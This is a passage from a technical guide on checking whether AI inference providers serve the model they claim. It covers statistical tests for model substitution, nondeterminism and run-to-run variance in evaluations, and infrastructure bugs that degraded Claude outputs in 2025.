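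The autumn 2026 figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones, but the rankings changed enough that an evaluator shouldn't rely on last year's check. Together AI fell from a tie for first place in 2025 to second from last in 2026, while Amazon rose from near the bottom to the top. Price is also a poor guide, since CoreWeave, the cheapest of the 15 providers per task, matched the reference. Reliability varied too, and DeepInfra's endpoint failed 31.6% of requests. An evaluator who marks failed requests as wrong answers would badly underrate the model there.

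Hosting the model oneself doesn't remove the problem. Nils Durner, who writes a technical blog, ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of graphics card and inference software. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more.

### Checks that are easy to fool

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues asked each model 500 times and learned only its family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Answers about size or precision were right less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt telling a model that it was Llama usually changed its answer.

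Benchmark scores can reveal a large fault like Azure's, but not a subtle one. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model while sending other questions to a cheaper one. If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature setting, it can blame the temperature for a lower score.

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, with the model always choosing its highest-scoring token, and no service matched their own copy's output on every prompt. They attribute the mismatches to differences in software and to the way graphics processors carry out calculations. Token probabilities are a stronger signal where a provider returns them. In March 2025, OpenAI's service returned the 20 highest at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

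### Comparing two sets of answers

A more reliable approach is to ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test on this idea. The evaluator picks about 25 prompts, collects ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model, the reference, and ten from the endpoint. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

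D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, an answer is on average as similar to the other group as to its own, and D is close to zero.

For one-word answers, similarity is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. Suppose ten reference answers about Australia's capital contain Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, while the endpoint answers Canberra once and Sydney nine times. Of the 45 pairs within the reference group, 24 match, or 53%. Of the 45 pairs within the endpoint's group, 36 match, or 80%. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each group, 34 match, or 34%. D is 0.53 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.34, or 0.65.

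To find out whether 0.65 is unusual, the evaluator pools all 20 answers, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups of ten and recalculates D. The shuffled groups are random, so their values of D show what chance alone produces. In this example, about 2% of shuffles give a D of 0.65 or more, so the p-value is about 0.02. An evaluator using the usual 5% level would conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference.

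In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included heavy quantization and watermarking, which marks text so that software can recognize it later. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, which is reassuring because most people treat those as the same model. It distinguished models from different families every time, but neighbouring Llama models only about three times in four.

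Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, all serving Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven endpoints deviated: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimization that changes the outputs.

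An endpoint can deviate from the reference without being worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Sample answers from Perplexity looked more uniform than the reference's, which could mean the provider had lowered the temperature. The paper discloses that Percy Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider learned about the study until its release.

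### Ranking each answer against a reference

The two-sample test needs several answers to the same prompt, and a dishonest provider might notice the repetition and route those requests to the real model. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once, so its traffic looks like an ordinary user's.

For each of 100 prompts, the evaluator collects one answer from the endpoint and generates 100 answers with the reference model. The reference model then scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. At each position the model orders all possible tokens from most to least likely, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. In the Canberra example, Canberra has rank 1 and scores 0, while Sydney has rank 2 and scores 0.69.

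The evaluator then works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers, as a fraction r between 0 and 1. If it scores higher than 90 of them, r is 0.9. When the endpoint runs the reference model, r is equally likely to land anywhere, so the values from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cheaper model tends to write words that the reference finds unlikely, and its values bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

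ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly evenly spread values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give ω² = 0.02, while values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61. An ω² above roughly 0.46 is significant at the 5% level.

The rank test was better than the two-sample test at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts and most 4-bit models. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, two other families of open models. On real services, both flagged Llama 3.2 3B from the providers Nebius and Novita. The two-sample test flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test flagged it about 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of every answer, which shifted the text by one character and affected the two-sample test because it compares answers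 position by position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the two-sample test's rate fell to 21%.

### Separating substitution from honest variation

The missing space is a harmless example of a general difficulty. Honest providers serve the same weights with different temperatures, cutoffs, default prompts and repetition penalties, all of which change the distribution of answers, and they often don't document these choices. A test that compares an endpoint with a single reference will therefore flag some honest providers, but loosening it to accept every honest setup may let a dishonest one pass. Mei and colleagues recalibrated versions of the two earlier tests to tolerate a range of honest configurations, and neither then detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. The team had adapted its rivals' methods itself, but it got the same result when it ran the two-sample test with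 something close to its original sampling.

*API-TAIL* relies on the fact that a legitimate setting shifts all the answers together, while substituting another model for some requests makes a few individual answers look out of place. It needs one answer to each prompt and a local copy of the claimed model, which scores the answers without generating any of its own during the audit.

The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. At a temperature of 1, Canberra had a probability of 67% and a surprisal of 0.41, while Sydney's surprisal was 1.41 and Melbourne's was 2.41. The model's average surprisal at that position, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.83. The excess surprisal is the token's surprisal minus this average, so it is 2.41 − 0.83 = 1.58 if the answer was Melbourne and 0.41 − 0.83 = −0.42 if it was Canberra. The probability-weighted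 variance of the surprisal is 0.42.

Adding up the excess over every token in an answer gives S, and adding up the variances gives V. The answer's score is

z = S / √V

Suppose an answer has S = 12 and V = 9. It was 12 units more surprising than expected under the claimed model, and the typical variation for an answer like this is √9 = 3 units, so z = 12/3 = 4. If the claimed model wrote the answer at the assumed temperature, z is approximately standard normal and exceeds 3 in only about one in 700 answers. A different model may use words that are improbable under the claimed model in that context, which would raise z.

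If an honest provider runs the model at a higher temperature than the evaluator assumed, many of its answers look surprising. The test therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects all the answers, but a few very surprising answers still stand out. At a 10% substitution rate, the fitted temperature for short Qwen answers rose only from 0.50 to 0.57. With a fixed temperature of 1, the test had no power in three of the four experimental setups.

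Finally, the evaluator counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulated 2,000 audits for each. They took the 95th percentile of the counts for each configuration and used the largest as the threshold. For 200 requests the thresholds were between 5 and 8, well above the count of about 0.3 that the normal approximation predicts.

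If a provider uses a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests, the expected number of substituted answers is 20. If 40% of those have a z above 3, that gives about eight, and a test with a threshold of seven would flag the provider slightly more than half the time.

The main experiment used two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The team collected 143,955 answers for about $30. To measure false alarms, it ran 4,000 simulated audits on each of 26 endpoints that it classed as honest. The worst false-alarm rate was 0.069, below the limit of 0.10 that the team had set, and most were below 0.01. The team classified the endpoints using what the providers advertised and a short probe, so the experiment can't rule out that one of the 26 substitutes another model too rarely for the test to detect.

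To simulate substitution, the team mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the genuine one. With 10% of answers substituted and 200 requests, the power to detect this was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, including all six with Gemma. The other three settings involved Qwen3.8-27B and its predecessor.

| Model substituted for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, answers up to 30 tokens | Power, answers up to 400 tokens |
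|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older sibling of a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Sending more requests did little to improve the 0.00 result. Even when the older model wrote a quarter of 400 answers, the test caught it only 7% of the time. The test did catch the same older model from another provider, so the developer's default settings presumably make the older model's writing hard for the test to distinguish from the newer one's. This weakness matters to evaluators because a likely way to get the wrong model is for a provider to fail to update or to quietly go back to the previous release.

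A flag doesn't identify the cause. One Qwen endpoint openly adds a system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though nothing suggests that its weights were wrong. The test also missed 4-bit versions when answers were short. The result depends, too, on which configurations the evaluator accepts as honest. When that set excluded repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269, because that endpoint uses one. A flag is a reason to repeat the audit and question the provider, but it isn't proof of fraud.

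### Closed models

All three tests need a trustworthy reference, which the evaluator can download for open-weight models. The rank test and *API-TAIL* also need the model's probabilities for every token, which in practice requires the weights. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the reference or the probabilities.

The two-sample test needs only text, so an evaluator can use the developer's own service as the reference when testing a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answers differed significantly from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. They also warn that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

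This doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the developer itself is serving the model it named. The developer could generate reference answers from the checkpoint in its signed statement, or score the evaluator's transcripts with that checkpoint and return the z values. Either check would catch honest mistakes, such as a server still running last month's weights, but not deliberate deception, because the developer would control both sides of the comparison.

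### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside. When the software starts, the chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one. NVIDIA supports this on its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips.

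A valid attestation would prove that particular code and weights were running on a genuine chip. If the developer has published the hash of a model's manifest, an evaluator could use that hash to check a closed model without seeing its weights. Attestation would also defeat partial substitution if each answer carried a signature from the protected area. Without these signatures, a provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

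Attestation wouldn't prove that the software works properly. The faulty setup for Kimi K2 would have produced a valid attestation, since the chip only reports what it loaded. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's maker, and someone has to establish that the expected hash belongs to the right model. Cai and colleagues therefore argue that the serving software has to be open source, so that outsiders can tell which code the hash represents.

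Protection slows the model modestly. In 2025, Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B, a small model, on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without protection. For a single request, the wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds and throughput fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider operates, throughput fell by only 3%, although the wait rose by 16%. A frontier model spread over many chips may behave differently.

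The main obstacle to hardware attestation is that providers have to choose to offer it. A few do for open-weight models. Phala's *MoonshotAI*, a sales page for Kimi K2 Thinking, lists hardware attestation and signed responses at $2 per million tokens, through a single provider, Tinfoil. Proving each calculation cryptographically would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but in a 2022 experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, one proof took 41 minutes for an image model thousands of times smaller than today's language models.

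### A check that takes an hour

Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Before spending a week's budget on an endpoint, an evaluator can catch the worst faults in an hour by running most requests in parallel.

1. **Settings, ten minutes.** Send 20 prompts several times at a temperature of 0 and again at 1. The answers should be nearly identical at 0 and vary at 1. If they vary equally at both, the endpoint is probably ignoring the setting. For a reasoning model, compare the number of reasoning tokens at low and high effort. This would have exposed Azure's fault in August 2025, when every level ran as medium.

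2. **Hidden text, five minutes.** Providers usually report how many input tokens they counted. For an open-weight model, apply the published chat template to a short message and count the tokens locally. If the local count is 20 and the provider reports 420, it has probably added a system prompt. Equal counts don't rule one out, because a provider may leave its own text out of the count.

3. **Tool calls, ten minutes.** Skip this if the evaluation uses no tools. Otherwise, send 100 requests with known reference results and count the valid calls. At the rates in vLLM's test, 100 requests would have given about 32 valid calls on Moonshot's service and about 5 on the faulty setup, so a small sample is enough to reveal a fault of that size.

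4. **Developer-reported scores, twenty minutes.** Run about 100 tasks from a benchmark for which the developer has published a score, and copy the developer's settings exactly. Moonshot, for example, reports 98.4% on AIME 2025 for Kimi K2.6 at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 98,304 tokens. Long answers are best because, according to Kimi, they reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that short ones hide.

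5. **Comparison with a reference, fifteen minutes.** Collect ten short answers to each of 25 ordinary prompts from the endpoint and from a reference, which can be a local copy or the developer's own service, and run the two-sample test. Gao and colleagues published the software. With a local copy and a threshold calibrated in advance, *API-TAIL* is better at finding partial substitution and costs at most 16 cents in requests plus a few minutes on a graphics processor. Calibrating the threshold for a new model takes much longer than an hour.

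In the fourth step, if the developer reports 80% and the evaluator runs 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points, so any score between about 72% and 88% is consistent with the claim. That is too few tasks to reliably detect a 3-point loss from quantization. Detecting it would take about 700 tasks, and even then the developer's higher score might come from a better prompt rather than better weights.

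If a check fails, the evaluator can start with a method from the engineer who debugged Kimi K2 on vLLM. The evaluator builds the full prompt by hand from the published template and sends it through the provider's raw text-completion interface, if there is one, to bypass the provider's own template. If the answers improve, the provider's template is at fault. If they don't, the evaluator can run the same tasks with another provider. When two providers' results match each other and the developer's, the evaluator should drop the provider whose results differ, or keep it and report the result as a score for that provider's service.

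## How far a repeated run can match the first

An evaluator who runs the same tasks on the same endpoint twice will usually get two different sets of answers. Whether this matters depends on what the second run was supposed to reproduce. The strictest aim is identical text, token for token. A looser aim is the same distribution, in which the model still answers Canberra 67% of the time when asked for Australia's capital, although any one attempt may give Sydney. The loosest is the same conclusion, such as that one model beats another.

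A repeated run can word its solutions differently on most problems and still reach nearly the same accuracy. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load, always taking the highest-scoring token. The wording of the solution changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

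Identical outputs help evaluators find bugs in a scaffold and let an auditor with the same weights and setup rerun a request and check the answer exactly. They don't make a score more accurate, because a lucky answer will recur in every run. Most evaluators should aim for repeated runs that reach the same conclusion, and should measure the distribution of results well enough to know how firm that conclusion is.

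### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but the scores can vary slightly between runs. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also do a huge number of additions for every token.

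The best-known account of why the order changes is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The server's software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, and the size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the evaluator can't see or control. Many people had blamed the graphics chip, which runs many calculations at once and might finish them in an unpredictable order, but the result never changed when the company multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on one chip.

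The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores and swap places. The changed token then becomes part of the model's input, so everything after it can change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

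The company rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch. With this fix, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the fix, or 42 after further work on one operation.

### Progress since 2025

Factors other than batch size also cause variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how outputs diverge with different hardware, software and numerical precision. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) notes that outputs can also change with the number of chips that share the model. Outputs may also change if the server splits a long prompt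 into pieces or reuses work stored from an earlier request.

The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes that build on the Thinking Machines fix. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, anyone hosting a model on a supported NVIDIA, AMD or Intel chip can turn on vLLM's mode by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of these modes by comparing the model's raw scores down to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched on every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, none of the four did, and one vLLM configuration matched on only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, but evaluators who need identical text should test the mode on their model. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

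The other obstacle has been that deterministic inference is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode adds 34% overhead, compared with 61.5% for the original fix. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed determinism slowed its whole batch by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing modes. *BlockLock* (2026) avoids special software by fixing the size and shape of the batches.

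These methods guarantee identical text only within one deployment, with the same chips, software version and settings. An evaluator who uses a commercial endpoint can't turn them on and shouldn't assume that the provider has.

### What a seed fixes

A seed determines the software's random draws, one number between 0 and 1 for each token. Each candidate token is assigned a share of that range equal to its probability. If Canberra has a probability of 66.52%, a draw below 0.6652 gives Canberra and a slightly higher one gives Sydney. The seed doesn't fix the probabilities, so if rounding lowers Canberra's share to 66.51% in a repeated run, a draw of 0.66515 that gave Canberra the first time now gives Sydney. This is rare for any one token, but more likely to happen somewhere in an answer thousands of tokens long.

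A seed can therefore reproduce an answer exactly only if the server also computes identical scores. Xin and colleagues combined seeding with identical scores and replayed 512 answers at a temperature of 1 with no differences. Even when the scores are identical, the sampling software can change a seeded answer. In SGLang's deterministic mode, this happened whenever another request in the batch used top-p or a temperature of zero.

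Seeds are still worth setting for the parts of an evaluation that the evaluator controls, such as the order of the tasks or the shuffling of multiple-choice answers. But repeated runs should each have a different seed. Five runs with the same seed on a deterministic server would be identical, and their zero spread would look like perfect precision.

### How much agent scores vary between runs

Suppose a benchmark has 100 agent tasks. The model always passes 30 of them, always fails 20, and has an even chance on each of the other 50. A task that the model passes with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number passed. The certain tasks add nothing and each uncertain one adds 0.25, so the standard deviation of a single run is

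√(50 × 0.25) = √12.5 ≈ 3.5 tasks, or 3.5 points

The average score is 55 with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so about a third of runs will fall below 51.5 or above 58.5. The variances of two runs add, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A score of 52 one day and 57 the next is therefore unremarkable. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 3.5/√5, or about 1.6 points.

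*AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. The overall index was more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, presumably because it combines pass/fail results with quality measures that vary less.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement. It covers three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If half of the 500 tasks each had a 50% chance of being solved, as in the worked example, the standard deviation would be about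 1.6 points, within the measured range.

A temperature of zero didn't reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold.

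Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real difference between two agents. With a standard deviation of s and a difference of d, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Developers often announce gains of this size from a single run.

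More capable models aren't necessarily steadier. At Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that passed. It is 1 for a task that always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that passes exactly half the time. They found low consistency across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The measure is somewhat generous with only five runs, since five attempts can't split evenly. An evenly uncertain task gets 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the 100-task example would score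 about 0.6 rather than 0.5.

Averages can also hide large differences between attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. This variation shrinks as a benchmark gets easier, because a task that the model is certain to pass adds none.

### Variation from the choice of tasks

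Repeating the runs shows how precisely the evaluator has measured the model's score on those 100 tasks. Readers usually want to know how the model would do on similar tasks, and a different hundred would have given a different score even if the model were perfectly consistent. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

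For N tasks with K runs each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

(B + W/K) / N

W is the within-task variance, p(1 − p), averaged over tasks, and B is the variance of p between tasks. In the example, W is 0.125 and B is 0.1225. The tasks in a benchmark are fixed, so B does not contribute to the variance of benchmark accuracy between runs.

| Runs per task | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
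|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 points |

More runs can't bring the last column below 3.5 points, but more tasks can. With 400 tasks of the same kind, that limit falls to 1.75 points.

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 5.0 here. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

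The balance between B and W also shows whether to spend extra money on more questions or more runs. NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of each question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions, so extra questions would help most. Extra runs would help more with the logic puzzles.

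A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by members of the same research group, urges NIST to make multiple runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting the variance for each task. One model may fail the same few tasks every time while another with the same average fails unpredictably, and a developer can work around the first kind of failure much more easily. The case for requiring multiple runs is strong for cheap benchmarks, but when a run costs tens of thousands of dollars, repeating a sample of the tasks is a reasonable compromise.

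### Websites, packages, clocks and graders

The calculations above assume that only the model's behaviour varies. In agent tests the environment also changes, and fixing the seed or using a deterministic server cannot prevent that.

**Live websites.** Rabanser and colleagues tested models on GAIA, a set of research questions that agents answer by browsing the open internet, and τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. The models were generally less consistent on GAIA, though the live web may not be the only reason, since the benchmarks differ in other ways. Where possible, an evaluator should give agents saved copies of the pages, and otherwise report the dates of the runs.

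An agent that installs a software library normally gets the newest release, which may break a solution that worked last week. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing every version in a container image (a packaged copy of the whole software environment). They can then record the image's hash, as they would for the model's weights.

**Time limits.** Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes per GAIA task. An agent that needs 200 steps of 2.5 seconds each finishes in 500 seconds, but if a busy server slows each step to 3.1 seconds, it runs out of time, and the same model can get a lower score. A limit on steps or tokens avoids this problem. If the evaluator needs a time limit, the log should record how long each call took.

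Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on those 26. A repeated run therefore needs the same versions of the tasks and answer key.

**Models in supporting roles.** Many evaluations use a second model to grade answers, and some use one to play the customer. The record needs each one's snapshot name, prompt and settings. The Princeton paper identifies its safety judge only as gpt-4o, a name OpenAI used for several dated versions. Suppose one version of a grader accepts 75 of a model's 100 answers, and the next version rejects 4% of those 75. The score falls to 72, although the answers are the same.

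Evaluators can isolate the effect of a change in the grader without running the tested model again. They can save the model's answers and grade the same set with both versions of the grader, so that any difference in scores comes from the grader. They can also grade the answers twice with one version to see how much its grades vary between runs, since batching can affect a grader's output even at a temperature of zero, as it can for any other model.

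### Stating the runs, the spread and the tolerance

A reader who repeats the test needs to know how many runs the evaluator did, how much they varied, and how close a new result has to be to count as agreement. A few lines are enough, such as these, with invented details:

We ran each of the 100 tasks five times between 2 and 6 November 2026, with a new seed each time. The runs scored 51, 53, 55, 57 and 60, with a mean of 55.2 and a standard deviation of 3.5. Five new runs in the same configuration agree with ours if their mean is within 4.3 points of 55.2.

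The tolerance comes from the standard deviation s, the number of original runs n and the number of repeat runs m:

tolerance = 1.96 × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

If nothing has changed, about 95% of repeats should fall within the tolerance. With a standard deviation between runs (s) of 3.5 points, the tolerance is 4.3 points for five runs against five, 7.5 for one run against five, and 9.7 for one against one. The evaluator should set the tolerance before anyone sees the repeat. A repeat within the tolerance doesn't prove that two versions of a model are equivalent, which takes a different test (see *Deciding whether a result still holds for a changed model*).

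Five runs give only a rough value for s, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The results for individual tasks give a steadier estimate. For a task that the model passed in a share p of K runs, the estimated variance is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), so three passes out of five give 0.30. The square root of the sum of these variances over all tasks is the estimated standard deviation of the number of tasks passed in a run. This assumes the tasks are independent. If the spread between whole runs is much larger than this estimate, something probably affected many tasks at once, such as a slow server or a website that was down for an afternoon.

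The number of runs needed depends on how close the result is to the point where the conclusion would change. A single run at 55 is probably enough to show that a model scores below 80. A tolerance of 4.3 points is too wide to show that the model beats a rival by 3 points, and getting the tolerance below 3 would take 11 runs of each model.

A single success in a repeated run would refute a claim that a model can't do a task, so an average is the wrong summary for such a claim. A model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a success rate of up to 45%, because a model with that rate would fail all five attempts 5% of the time. After 20 failures in a row, the same calculation gives a limit of 14%. The report should give the number of attempts for each task it says the model can't do, so that readers can work out which success rates the failures rule out.

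## Noticing changes during the test and keeping the model afterwards

The tolerances for repeated runs apply only if the provider served the same model each time. An evaluator who tests through an endpoint can't establish that in advance, so they have to check the model periodically during the study. The American rules allow the same approach when a laboratory hasn't determined a substance's stability beforehand. After the study, someone has to keep enough of the model, or enough evidence about it, to settle a dispute over the result.

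### Three infrastructure bugs in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) on September 17.

| Bug | Began | What it affected | Time until a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak | 30 days |
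| Corrupted output | August 25 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 3 to 8 days |
| Most likely token dropped | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 9 to 18 days |

In the first case, Anthropic's router sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a much longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this far more common, and the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably would too. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

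The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third bug was in the software that picks the most likely tokens, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. If it had dropped Canberra in the earlier example, the model would have answered Sydney 73% of the time. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug with a workaround in December 2024 and exposed it when they removed the workaround.

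According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened an investigation in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first of three bugs began. Its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms.

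A fault like this has little effect on an average score. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passed 80% of a set of tasks, but 60% when requests went to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the average would fall by 0.16 percentage points, too little to notice. Even if 16% were affected, it would fall by only 3.2 points.

Two of the three bugs were in the router and the sampling software, which Anthropic excludes from its promise that a model ID stays fixed.

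### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next case involved the software around the model. On April 23, 2026, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributed weeks of complaints about its programming tool to three changes it had made. The API was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights were also unaffected.

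On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. The company told users about the change in the program and reversed it on April 7.

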